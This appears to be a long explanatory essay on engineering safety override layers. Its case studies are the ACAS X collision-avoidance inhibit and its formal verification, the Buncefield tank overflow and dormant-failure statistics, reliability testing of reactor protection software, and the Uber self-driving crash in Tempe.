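| The jet has spoken alerts based on ADS-B | The crew gets alerts with the helicopter's position 59 and 35 seconds before the collision |
| The jet has ACAS Xa with the existing inhibit | The traffic advisory comes 8 seconds earlier, but no resolution advisory follows |
| The jet has ACAS Xa with the inhibit lowered to 300 feet | The risk of a near midair collision falls by more than 90 percent |
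| The helicopter has a development version of ACAS Xr, and the jet keeps its inhibit | The risk falls by more than 50 percent |

ACAS Xr is the version of ACAS X for helicopters. A *near midair collision* is when two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

Comparing the second and third rows shows the effect of the inhibit. Better sensing and logic alone gave the crew more time to look, but they received an instruction only when the inhibit altitude was also lowered. The ACAS Xa results did not depend on ADS-B signals from the helicopter, which was not broadcasting any. Homendy found that the missing broadcasts did not contribute to the accident, because the jet could not have received them.

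These simulations measure only the benefit of the new limit, in one encounter, and assume the crew follows the instruction. They do not show how many false advisories crews would get during ordinary landings with a 300-foot inhibit. The new limit also suits this accident closely. If the jet was descending at 700 feet per minute, it dropped below 300 feet only about two seconds before the impact. At that rate, if the collision had happened at 150 feet, advisories would have been inhibited for about the last 13 seconds.

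### What the investigators asked for and what has changed

The NTSB issued 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA, according to its *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). The ones that concern this layer ask the FAA to:

- study whether ACAS Xa can safely use lower inhibit altitudes and, if so, require airlines to install the revised version;
- require ACAS X on new and existing aircraft that must now carry TCAS;
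- require ACAS Xr on helicopters in the busiest airport airspace once its standard is complete;
- require ADS-B In wherever ADS-B Out is already compulsory;
- add the other aircraft's position to the spoken traffic advisory.

The request for a study reflects a gap in the evidence. At an NTSB hearing in August 2025, industry experts generally agreed that ACAS Xa might identify real threats better at low altitude, but they questioned whether landing aircraft could climb or descend fast enough. A new altitude limit could also complicate training for crews who fly aircraft with TCAS II as well.

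The FAA approved a technical standard for ACAS Xa in 2020 and stopped accepting applications to certify new TCAS designs in 2022. The Air Current reported in 2026 that the FAA had still not certified a commercial ACAS Xa product. The FAA told the NTSB in November 2024 that existing requirements for ADS-B In were adequate, but an FAA official supported a broader requirement at the 2025 hearing. The FAA has also reduced the number of situations in which a collision alert would be needed. It closed the stretch of helicopter route where the collision happened, and KSL's *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* reports that controllers may no longer rely solely on pilots to see and avoid each other.

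The Senate's ROTOR Act would require nearly all civil and military aircraft that must have ADS-B Out to have ADS-B In as well by the end of 2031. In early 2026, it fell one vote short of the two-thirds majority it needed in the House. The House's rival ALERT Act would order a study of the inhibit altitudes. In its analysis of that bill, the NTSB objected that it did not fully carry out the recommendation. A rulemaking committee would only have to consider the study's results.

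Negotiators from both chambers agreed in principle on 17 November 2026, as Walsh (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*. By early December, they had not settled the rules for military aircraft, according to AVweb's *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA*. The Army had planned to resume training flights near the airport that month but postponed them.

An ADS-B In requirement would give pilots better information about nearby traffic, but it would not by itself change the low-altitude inhibit. A landing crew could receive an earlier and more precise warning and still get no resolution advisory.

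### A proof about ACAS X advisories

TCAS II follows fixed rules, whereas ACAS X looks up its advice in a large table. Its designers wrote a probabilistic model of how two aircraft might move, with a large penalty for a near midair collision and a small one for each advisory. A computer then scored every possible advisory in many situations. In flight, the system interpolates between the nearest entries and chooses the advisory with the best score. The size of the penalties sets the balance between missed and false triggers.

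Because the table is too large to verify directly, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, proved which advisories are safe in which situations and then compared the table with the result. They worked with the ACAS X development team.

Their model is a *hybrid system*, meaning that it combines discrete decisions with continuous motion. It repeats three steps any number of times:

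1. The system keeps its current advisory or chooses a new one that passes a safety test.
2. The pilot chooses any vertical acceleration that complies with the advisory.
3. Both aircraft move according to their equations of motion.

The safety test defines a *safe region*, the set of positions and speeds from which following the advisory cannot lead to a near midair collision. For an instruction to climb, the calculation starts with the least the pilot may do. Suppose the aircraft has vertical speed *v*, the advisory demands at least *u*, and the pilot accelerates upward at *a*. The height gained after *t* seconds is

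*vt* + *at*²/2 until the aircraft reaches *u*, and *ut* − (*u* − *v*)²/(2*a*) after that.

A pilot who climbs harder will be above this path, so the other aircraft is in the safe region if, at every moment, it is more than 500 feet away horizontally or more than 100 feet below the path.

For example, two aircraft might be flying level towards each other at the same altitude, closing at 500 feet per second (about 296 knots). One is told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The model uses a vertical acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared. The aircraft needs 5.6 seconds to gain 100 feet, so the two must start at least 3,280 feet apart, including the 500-foot margin. If the pilot flies level for five seconds before reacting, the distance rises to about 5,780 feet. The full model also allows for a pilot who accelerates in the wrong direction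 during the delay.

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) prove the complete theorem in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*. If the aircraft start in a safe region and every advisory passes the test, no near midair collision occurs in any run of the model. They checked the proof with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid systems. Like NASA's machine-checked proof of a Simplex switch, this proof assumes that positions and speeds are known exactly. It also assumes that the pilot complies and that the other aircraft flies straight at a constant speed.

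*Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) estimates that this work took hundreds of hours of human effort and presents a method that generates such safe regions automatically.

### Billions of counterexamples

Jeannin and colleagues then checked the advice at all 648.6 billion points in the table. They counted a point as a counterexample if the table's advice failed the safety test and some other advisory would have passed. With a three-second pilot delay, 2.3 percent of the points, or about 15 billion, were counterexamples. The other 97.7 percent included points where no available advisory passed the test, so not all of them were safe.

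One counterexample from the 2016 paper shows how an alert can cause a collision. An aircraft is climbing at 33 feet per second. Another is 4,000 feet ahead and 600 feet higher, descending at 25 feet per second. They are closing at 200 feet per second, so they will pass in 20 seconds. Without an alert, the first aircraft climbs 660 feet and the second descends 500, so the first passes 560 feet above the second. The table's advice is "do not climb". If the pilot obeys at once, the first aircraft levels off after gaining about 68 feet, and the second passes only 32 feet above it.

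The ACAS X team had found the same behaviour in simulations and was already correcting it. In a similar case from the 2015 paper, the cause was a poor estimate of when the aircraft would pass, and the comparison led the team to improve that part of the system.

In other counterexamples, the table failed to issue an advisory when it should have. In one, the other aircraft was 150 feet away horizontally, 1,000 feet higher and descending at 3,000 feet per minute.

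Many of the 15 billion counterexamples were less serious than they appear, because the first test assumes that the pilot follows one advisory forever. In practice, ACAS X often starts with mild advice, to avoid disturbing the pilot, and strengthens it later. Jeannin and colleagues therefore defined a weaker condition, "safeable", for advice that a later advisory can still correct. Depending on the assumed delays and accelerations, between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples remained. These deserve the most attention, because the table's advice may lead to a situation that no later advisory can correct, even though a safe alternative existed.

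### Why the proof did not cover the inhibit

The proof, as Jeannin and colleagues carried it out, would not have exposed the low-altitude gap. Their model includes the other aircraft's height relative to the first but not height above the ground, so an encounter at 300 feet is the same as one at 30,000 feet. For an aircraft flying level at 300 feet, an instruction to descend at 1,500 feet per minute could count as safe in the model, although following it would put the aircraft into the ground in about 14 seconds.

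The comparison also left out the suppression of advisories near the ground. ACAS X adjusts the table's scores during flight to account for the ground, among other things, but Jeannin and colleagues checked only the table, partly because including the adjustments would have made an already huge calculation far larger. A table entry could pass every check and still have no effect near a runway, because the system suppresses the advisory there.

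Engineers could extend the method to include the inhibit. In the 2015 model, giving no advisory counts as safe only if a safe advisory could follow one second later. The inhibit blocks any such advisory below 900 feet in a descent. If the model included height and the inhibit, giving no advisory would count as unsafe whenever two aircraft were on a collision course and a safe manoeuvre was available. The model would also need to exclude manoeuvres that hit the ground. ACAS Xr has a similar mode that treats the ground as another intruder so that it can keep issuing alerts at low altitude.

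The Washington encounter also violated the assumption of straight flight. The jet had just turned towards the runway, and the helicopter began moving left in the last few seconds. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) relax this assumption by treating an encounter as a game in which the other pilot may make the worst possible choices. They prove that a safe response exists under stated conditions, including a limit on how sharply the other aircraft can manoeuvre. Their model represents height only relative to the other aircraft.

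The designers of TCAS II created the gap on purpose, so they would have learned little about its existence from even an extended proof. They could have used such a proof to identify which low-altitude encounters had a safe way out. To decide whether to lower the inhibit altitude, they would still have needed to know how often the system would raise false alerts during ordinary landings and how dangerous it would be for pilots to obey them.

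## The 2005 Buncefield overflow and protection that is almost never called on

An override layer at the Buncefield oil depot, north-west of London, was out of action because a padlock was missing and nobody on the site understood its purpose. This gap in protection was accidental, unlike the deliberate inhibit in TCAS II. On 11 December 2005, the layer failed to stop a petrol tank from overflowing. The explosion that followed injured more than 40 people and started the largest peacetime fire Britain had seen.

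### The night of the overflow

HSE and the Environment Agency, which together form the "Competent Authority" that regulates such sites, investigated for more than four years. They published their account, *Buncefield*, after the criminal trials had ended.

Tank 912 could hold 6 million litres and had two forms of level control. A gauge measured the petrol level, displayed it in the control room and set off three alarms at rising levels. The override layer was an independent switch above the highest alarm level. It was supposed to sound a final alarm and close the valves on the incoming pipelines, whatever the gauge showed.

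Petrol began flowing into Tank 912 at 18:50 on Saturday. At 03:05 the next morning, the gauge stuck and kept displaying the same level while the tank went on filling, so none of the three alarms could sound. The supervisors relied on those alarms to control filling, and the tank's window was at or near the back of a stack of windows on the only screen.

The switch had not acted, and at 05:37 petrol began to spill from vents in the tank roof. A cloud of vapour spread in the still air until it was about 360 metres across. Somebody pressed the fire alarm at 06:01, which started the firewater pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. By then, more than 250,000 litres had escaped. Nobody died, but the fire engulfed more than 20 tanks and burned for five days.

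### A test lever and a missing padlock

The switch worked mechanically. A lid floated on the petrol, and if it rose too high, it lifted a weight that hung from the switch. The weight raised a magnet, the magnet operated an electrical contact, and the contact started the shutdown. So that technicians could test the circuit without overfilling the tank, the manufacturer, TAV Engineering, added a lever with three positions:

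| Lever position | Effect on a high-level switch |
|---|---|
| Up | Sets off the alarm circuit, as if the lid had reached the switch |
| Horizontal | Normal operation |
| Down | Disables the switch |

The lever's lowest position was useful only to customers who installed the switch to detect low levels. On Tank 912, it only disabled the protection. A padlock was meant to hold the lever horizontal, but TAV did not make the padlock's importance clear. Motherwell Control Systems, the contractor that installed the switch in July 2004, left the padlock off, apparently because its staff thought the lock was only there to prevent tampering. After each periodic test, the lever was either already in the disabled position or free to fall into it.

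The test could not expose this fault because raising the lever set off the alarm whether the lever had started out horizontal or had been hanging down for months. Raising it took the switch out of its failed state, and letting go could put it back. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, notes in its *Loss Prevention Bulletin* that maintenance tests indicated a working switch while operating staff said otherwise. TAV later added a pin that stops the lever from dropping below the horizontal, so the switch no longer depends on somebody replacing a padlock.

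There had been plainer signs of trouble with the gauge, which had stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service on 31 August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle, and sometimes called Motherwell, but nobody identified the cause. Supervisors did not record the failures in the electronic defect log, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck. The control screen also had a red emergency stop button that was supposed to close the tank valves, but nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors did not know this.

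Unlike the two frozen vanes on the Airbus flights, the gauge and the switch failed for different reasons, but the same contractor looked after them. The Competent Authority found that the failings of each had made the site depend more on the other. The courts convicted five companies and ordered them to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*.

### How dormant failures add up

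The *probability of failure on demand* (PFD) is the chance that a protective function does not work when a demand arises. For a device that can go years without a demand, the PFD depends heavily on how long a fault can stay hidden.

Suppose that dangerous faults that nobody notices occur at a constant rate *r*. If a test has just shown that the device works, the chance that it is dead *t* hours later is 1 − e^(−*rt*), or about *rt* while that number is small. The chance rises from zero after one test to about *rT* just before the next, *T* hours later. A demand may come at any moment in between, so the average is about

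PFD ≈ *rT*/2.

With one such fault per million hours and a test every year (8,760 hours), the PFD is about 0.0044, or one in 228. If nobody tests the same device for ten years, its average PFD over that time is about 0.043, or one in 23, and the chance that it has failed by the end of the tenth year is 8.4 percent.

The number of accidents also depends on how often demands arise. The gauge stuck 14 times in 102 days, a rate of about 50 times a year. If one in 25 of these failures happened while the tank was filling and nobody noticed in time, there would be two demands a year on the switch. A switch with a PFD of 0.0044 would then allow one overflow in about 114 years, while a disabled switch would allow two a year.

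The IEC 61508 standard sorts rarely used protective functions into four *safety integrity levels* (SILs) according to their average PFD. SIL 1 covers values from 0.1 down to 0.01, and each higher level is ten times stricter. The example device meets the numerical limit for SIL 2 if it is tested yearly, but only the SIL 1 limit if it goes untested for ten years. The standard also sets requirements for how engineers design and check the equipment, so a low calculated PFD alone is not enough to qualify for a level.

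### What a test covers

The formula *rT*/2 assumes that a test finds every fault and leaves the device working. Neither was true at Buncefield.

The lever set off the alarm circuit without moving the floating lid, so a passed test was evidence that the circuit worked, but not that a rising lid would lift the weight. Any test that injects its signal after the sensor likewise leaves the sensor unchecked.

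*Test coverage* is the share of dangerous faults that a test can reveal. If the coverage is *c*, and the remaining faults last until a complete test or a replacement after *L* hours, then

PFD ≈ *crT*/2 + (1 − *c*)*rL*/2.

If the same device has a yearly test that finds 80 percent of faults and a complete overhaul every ten years, its PFD is 0.0035 + 0.0088, or about 0.012, nearly three times the figure for a perfect yearly test. Monthly tests would reduce it only to about 0.009, because they would still miss the same 20 percent of faults.

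A test can also cause the failure. If a fraction *q* of tests leave the device disabled until the next one, the PFD rises by about *q*. Suppose one test in 50 ends with the lever down. With yearly tests, the PFD is about 0.024. Monthly tests reduce it only to about 0.020, because each test is another chance to leave the lever in the wrong place.

Frequent testing can also raise the PFD if the plant keeps running while the device is out of service. A test that takes *h* hours then adds *h*/*T* to the PFD. The sum *rT*/2 + *h*/*T* is smallest when *T* = √(2*h*/*r*). For a two-hour test of the example device, that is 2,000 hours, or about every 12 weeks. The depot could have avoided this increase by not filling the tank during the test.

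A test would have revealed the fault at Buncefield only if the technician had first locked the lever in its working position and then lifted the weight, as the floating lid would.

### Shutting down when power or a signal is lost

The rate *r* includes only faults that stay hidden. The "de-energise to trip" principle lowers *r* because some faults that would otherwise stay hidden cause an immediate shutdown instead.

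Suppose a switch and its wiring suffer five dangerous faults per million hours, and a design of this kind turns four of them into shutdowns. With yearly tests, the PFD falls from about 0.022 to 0.0044. In exchange, a depot with 30 such switches would have about one unnecessary shutdown a year.

This would not have prevented the overflow of Tank 912. A switch with its lever down gives the same signal as a working switch above a half-full tank. The stuck gauge also kept sending a valid reading, so there was no loss of signal to detect.

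Comparing the gauge reading with the flow into the tank could have revealed that the gauge was faulty. For much of the night, petrol was arriving at 550 cubic metres an hour, enough to fill about 9 percent of the tank every hour. The Competent Authority notes that later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm when level and filling data disagreed. According to JRC, the European Commission's research centre, the installed version could already compare a tank's intended movement with its actual movement, but this function was apparently not set up correctly for Tank 912 that weekend.

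Supervisors had also brought a small alarm clock into the control room, partly to remind them when tanks were nearly full. Like the 30-second limit on a garage door, the clock relied on elapsed time, so it needed no level sensor. But supervisors had to estimate the flow correctly to set it, and shortly before the explosion the flow in the pipeline rose to 900 cubic metres an hour without their knowledge.

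### How many demands a claim needs

The calculations so far assume that the fault rate is known. Engineers usually have no such rate for software, because programs fail when a particular combination of inputs triggers a design error, not because they wear out. One way to estimate a program's PFD is to present it with many demands and count the failures.

If a device fails on a share *p* of demands, the chance that it passes *n* independent demands is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the true share is below *p*, engineers need enough successes to bring that chance down to 5 percent. This gives

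*n* = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

Showing that a device fails no more than once in a thousand demands, on average, takes about 3,000 demands without a failure. A device that fails more often than that would get through all 3,000 less than one time in twenty.

| Safety integrity level | Average PFD | Failure-free demands needed to show that the PFD is below the band's upper limit |
|---|---|---|
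| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | About 30 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | About 300 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | About 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | About 30,000 |

The number of tests needed depends on the confidence level. A report written for ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, gives about 46,000 tests to show a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of one in 10,000 with 99 percent confidence, and about 7,000 with 50 percent. The lower figure is useful in plant-wide risk models, where most other numbers are best estimates and a very cautious figure for software would distort the total.

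A single failure in the series raises the number required for 95 percent confidence from 3/*p* to about 4.7/*p*. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes an approach by Littlewood and Wright, who keep the failure in the count and assume that the repair changed nothing. This is more cautious than restarting the count from zero after fixing the fault, as engineers may want to do.

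The rule also requires tests that are independent and resemble real demands. Suppose a program fails on a type of accident that makes up 2 percent of real demands, but the test generator never produces that type. The program can pass a million tests and still have a PFD of at least 0.02. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) lists pessimistic explanations for a perfect score that engineers must rule out before they rely on it, including such an error in the generator and a run of "easy" inputs. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, found that assuming independence can make reliability estimates extremely optimistic.

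### The case against very high reliability claims

Some requirements, such as civil aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flying hours, are far stricter than this kind of testing can support. The limit is reasonable, since even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of a catastrophic failure over 30 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer can conclude from a period of perfect operation. For one who starts out with no opinion about the failure rate, they showed that after *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another *t* hours is

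*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

The system therefore has only an even chance of running for the same length of time again without failure. To establish even odds of a billion failure-free hours, an observer must first watch the system run that long without failing, which would take about 114,000 years.

They also found diminishing returns from testing and repair. In one command and control system, the total test time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. The remaining faults are harder to find, and removing each one improves the program less.

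NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for more than a million years on average before its first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

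They then asked whether engineers could extrapolate from how a program improves during debugging. Using data from six programs, they assumed that each repair would keep reducing the failure rate by the same factor. Even so, finding just the last bug that needed fixing would take 45,000 to 680,000 years, depending on the program.

These figures apply to software that runs continuously, such as flight controls that process ten inputs a second. A protective device that acts only on rare demands is much easier to test, because a computer can supply in a day the demands of many centuries. Butler and Finelli calculated the expected time to the first failure for the same target, assuming that each test takes a tenth of a second:

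| Inputs in real operation | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.32 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

They warn that slow systems usually take much longer than a tenth of a second per test, and that somebody or something must also check each answer.

In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) deny that they had set a fixed limit, such as a PFD of one in 10,000. What engineers can show depends on the system and on how much testing they can do. They also note that once simulation makes it practical to run a huge number of tests, the main doubt may become whether the test equipment and the program that checks the results can be trusted.

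### How prior evidence and proof can reduce the testing

An engineer usually has some opinion of a program before testing it. A short, carefully designed program with a machine-checked proof deserves more trust than an unknown one, so it may need less testing.

A simplified calculation shows how much. Suppose the engineer is 90 percent sure that the software contains no fault at all. In the remaining 10 percent of cases, its PFD is at least one in a thousand. After *n* successes, the remaining doubt is at most

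0.1 × e^(−*n*/1000) / (0.9 + 0.1 × e^(−*n*/1000)).

This drops to 5 percent after about 750 tests, a quarter of the usual 3,000. If the engineer is initially only 50 percent sure, reaching 5 percent takes about 2,900 tests, so the prior evidence removes the need for only about 100 tests.

The saving depends on whether the 90 percent is justified. The developer's record could justify it. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method has succeeded in all *n* of its earlier uses, and nothing else is known, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Eight fault-free programs out of eight would justify 90 percent, provided that the new program is similar and somebody knows the first eight had no faults. Companies rarely have such evidence. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

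A proof can provide stronger support, although Littlewood and Strigini point out that it may contain errors. It also covers only a model of the system, as the Simplex and ACAS X proofs do.

Littlewood and Strigini accept that combining test results with other evidence gives more confidence than either alone, but expect only a modest improvement. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues treat the uncertainty as unavoidable and work out what an expert with limited confidence can still claim. I find that a more useful starting point than demanding certainty.

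### Simulated demands on reactor protection software

A nuclear reactor's protection system monitors quantities such as temperature, pressure and coolant flow, and shuts the reactor down if they leave the safe range. Conditions that require a shutdown are rare, so engineers simulate them to test the system. Developers of monitors for AI agents plant test cases for the same reason.

British engineers planned a programme of this kind for the Sizewell B power station as early as 1992, as Tooley and Stokes (1992), in *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system [at Sizewell B]*, describe. A more recent American project shows the method in detail. Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues (2017), in *Development of A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Safety-Related Digital System*, tested the computer that protects an experimental cooling loop in a test reactor at Idaho National Laboratory.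 They worked in five steps:

1. They took the 200 most likely combinations of equipment failures that would require a shutdown from the reactor's existing risk assessment.
2. They drew 10,000 cases from this list, choosing likelier combinations more often.
3. They varied the details at random. A failing valve, for example, might take anywhere from 15 to 45 seconds to close.
4. They simulated the resulting temperatures, pressures and flows.
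5. They fed these values to the protection computer as sensor signals and recorded whether and when it ordered a shutdown.

They reported no failures in 10,000 tests and estimated an average PFD of one in 10,000, which was the design goal. By the 3/*p* rule, the same result supports only a PFD of about three in 10,000 at 95 percent confidence. This figure is higher because it is a cautious upper limit rather than an average.

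The count of zero also depended on how the team defined a failure, which mattered as much to the result as the number of tests. In the first run, 27 shutdown orders came late and 964 came early. The team removed artificial noise from the signals, improved the calibration and repeated all the tests. This time, 45 came late and 16 early. After further analysis, the team attributed these to small inaccuracies in the signal conversion modules and did not count them as failures. Had it counted the late ones, the estimated PFD would have been about 46 times the goal. That would probably have been too harsh, because the team's time limit was stricter than the design required.

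Tests of this kind can find faults that a design review misses. At EDF Energy, which runs Britain's nuclear power stations, engineers tested a device that must raise an alarm when the strain in a structure changes by more than 60 units in seven seconds. Kuball (2024), in *Black Box Testing for Functional Safety*, reports that the device missed some changes just beyond the threshold because an undocumented feature rounded its time setting down to the nearest five seconds.

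If the device then looked for 60 units in five seconds, its threshold was 12 units a second instead of the intended 8.6 or so. It would have missed a real demand with a steady change of 10 units a second but passed an ordinary test with a very fast change. The engineers corrected the setting and ran a new series of more than 3,000 tests without a failure. About a tenth of these tests also included a fault such as a broken wire or a loss of power.

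EDF and Areva proposed 5,000 tests on the real equipment for the protection system of the UK EPR, the reactor design now under construction at Hinkley Point C. ONR's *Protection System Independent Confidence Building Measures* records that the regulator still expected 50,000. At 99 percent confidence, 5,000 failure-free tests support a PFD of about one in 1,100, and 50,000 support about one in 11,000.

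Littlewood and Strigini put the required probability of failure for that protection system at one in a billion per demand. Demonstrating this with 95 percent confidence would take 3 billion failure-free tests, or about 5,700 years at one test a minute. Any claim at that level must rest almost entirely on other evidence, such as analysis of the code and design.

Tests that use simulated signals also leave out the sensors. In Idaho, a computer supplied the readings that real sensors would have sent, and EDF Energy's engineers tested the alarm devices without the strain gauges. A sensor could have stuck in service, as the gauge on Tank 912 did, without affecting any test result.

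## Automatic emergency braking and the 2018 Tempe crash

Engineers can test a reactor's protection computer with simulated readings because the trigger compares a few measured quantities with fixed limits. A car's emergency braking software must instead infer from camera images, radar echoes or lidar (laser distance measurements) whether something is ahead, what it is and where it is going, often partly by using software trained on examples. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, although its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact.

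### How an emergency brake decides to act

A typical system works in four stages:

1. *Detection.* The sensors register an object and its position.
2. *Classification.* The software labels the object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a cyclist or something else.
3. *Path prediction.* From the label and the object's recent movement, the software estimates where it will go.
4. *Time to collision.* If the predicted path crosses the car's own, the software divides the distance by the closing speed, as TCAS II does. The system warns the driver when the result falls below one threshold and brakes below a lower one.

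The label helps predict what an object will do, since a parked van will probably stay where it is and a person at the kerb may step out. It also helps prevent false triggers. Land Line's *NHTSA* reports complaints from American truck drivers that the shadow of an overpass, or a guardrail on a bend, had set off their brakes. In some cases under federal investigation, the truck stopped completely in a traffic lane with nothing in front of it.

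A system that brakes only for objects it recognises avoids many of these stops, but its trigger condition then depends on the classifier's output, so every classifier error carries over to the trigger. If a learned classifier fails to recognise a person in unusual clothing, the condition "pedestrian ahead" evaluates to false, and the brakes stay off however high their priority.

### How the test car lost track of a pedestrian

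The Uber car was a modified Volvo XC90 with one lidar unit, eight radars and eleven cameras. It was driving itself at about 45 mph, after dark but under street lighting, when Herzberg began to push a bicycle across the road from the left. There was no crosswalk. The NTSB report on the crash reconstructs what the software made of her:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
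| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
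| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a "goal" that depended on its label. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane normally had the goal of continuing along that lane. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's past positions. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was already in the car's way.

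Each time the system relabelled Herzberg, it therefore lost the evidence that she was moving sideways. If she walked at 1.4 metres per second, a normal pace, she covered nearly eight metres between the first detection and the impact. A program that kept her past positions could have projected her path into the car's lane without classifying her.

The software never labeled the woman a pedestrian, because its design did not consider people crossing away from a crosswalk. Even with the right label, it would not have assigned her a goal at that spot. It might still have predicted that she would cross, but only if it had kept the same label long enough to measure her speed.

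### The one-second delay and the braking limit

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer right, around the pedestrian. At 1.2 seconds, it calculated that she was fully in the car's path, and steering around her was no longer possible. The software first registered an emergency at this point.

Uber's engineers had defined an emergency as any situation where avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the system held back its brakes for one second to prevent violent manoeuvres after false alarms, which Uber called "action suppression". During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The human operator could also take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the second began.

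If the car could still avoid the collision within the two limits when the one second ended, it braked as hard as the limits allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, rather than braking hard to make the crash less severe.

The delay started only when avoiding the crash already required more braking than the system was allowed to use. At 45 mph, a car travels 20 metres during the one-second delay, so the permitted braking could then prevent the crash only if the object had moved away or the first estimate had been wrong.

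The recorded speeds allow a rough calculation of how each rule affected the impact speed. Starting from 20 m/s, a car that brakes within Uber's limits stops in about 42 metres. The car was that far from the point of impact about 2.2 seconds before the crash, but the software registered an emergency a full second later, with about 22 metres left. If Uber had removed the delay but kept the same limits, the car would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph instead of 39, because the braking would still have been building up. Police estimated that the car could decelerate at 0.92 g on that road. If it had braked that hard after a lag of 0.3 seconds, the impact speed would have been about 19 mph.

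The second step of the five-step chain worked because the radar and then the lidar registered a demand in good time. The third step failed for 4.4 seconds, while the monitor's test stayed false. Action suppression then blocked the fourth step for one more second, and the braking limit meant that the fifth could do almost nothing.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes, and to apply the maximum permitted braking even when that can only make a crash less severe. Fortune (2019) reported that the company told investigators the new version would have started to brake more than four seconds before impact, which would have left plenty of room to brake. But the engineers already knew the details of this crash when they made the changes, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle the next unfamiliar situation.

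### The operator and Volvo's disabled brakes

Uber relied mainly on the operator to intervene in an emergency. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and had looked down about six seconds before the crash. The system's alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

The operator repeatedly looked down at the centre console that evening, for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. HSE's usual assumption that a person fails to respond correctly to one alarm in ten looks optimistic for somebody watching a machine that rarely needs intervention. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely checked the camera recordings of their behaviour.

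The car had another override layer, Volvo's own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. It switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the systems' radars used the same frequencies and might have misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands from the two systems.

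The second reason is that there was no rule for settling conflicts between the two systems' braking commands. The companies avoided these conflicts by disabling the automatic emergency braking, even though it was a finished product and the self-driving system was still in development. Always applying the harder braking command would have solved this problem, but not the radar interference.

Volvo simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and direction. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. In 17 variations, the car slowed enough for her to get out of its way. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

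These figures come from the manufacturer, and the simulation assumed ideal sensors. The pedestrian function worked only up to 43 mph, and the car was travelling at between 43 and 44 mph when the simulated brakes came on, so the real system would have been at the edge of its range. It might still have worked, but it could not brake the car while it was switched off.

### Test dummies in reflective clothing

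Production systems have improved since 2018, but controlled tests show that whether they detect a pedestrian can depend on what the pedestrian is wearing. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) describes a set of such tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. The institute drove three 2023 models, a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester, at 25 mph towards an adult dummy crossing at a crosswalk at night.

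The dummy wore one of four outfits: black clothes, black clothes with a reflective running jacket, black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, or white clothes. The crosswalk was unlit, lit to 10 lux, or lit to the 20 lux that federal guidance recommends. Each combination got up to three trials, with the dummy starting from either side of the road.

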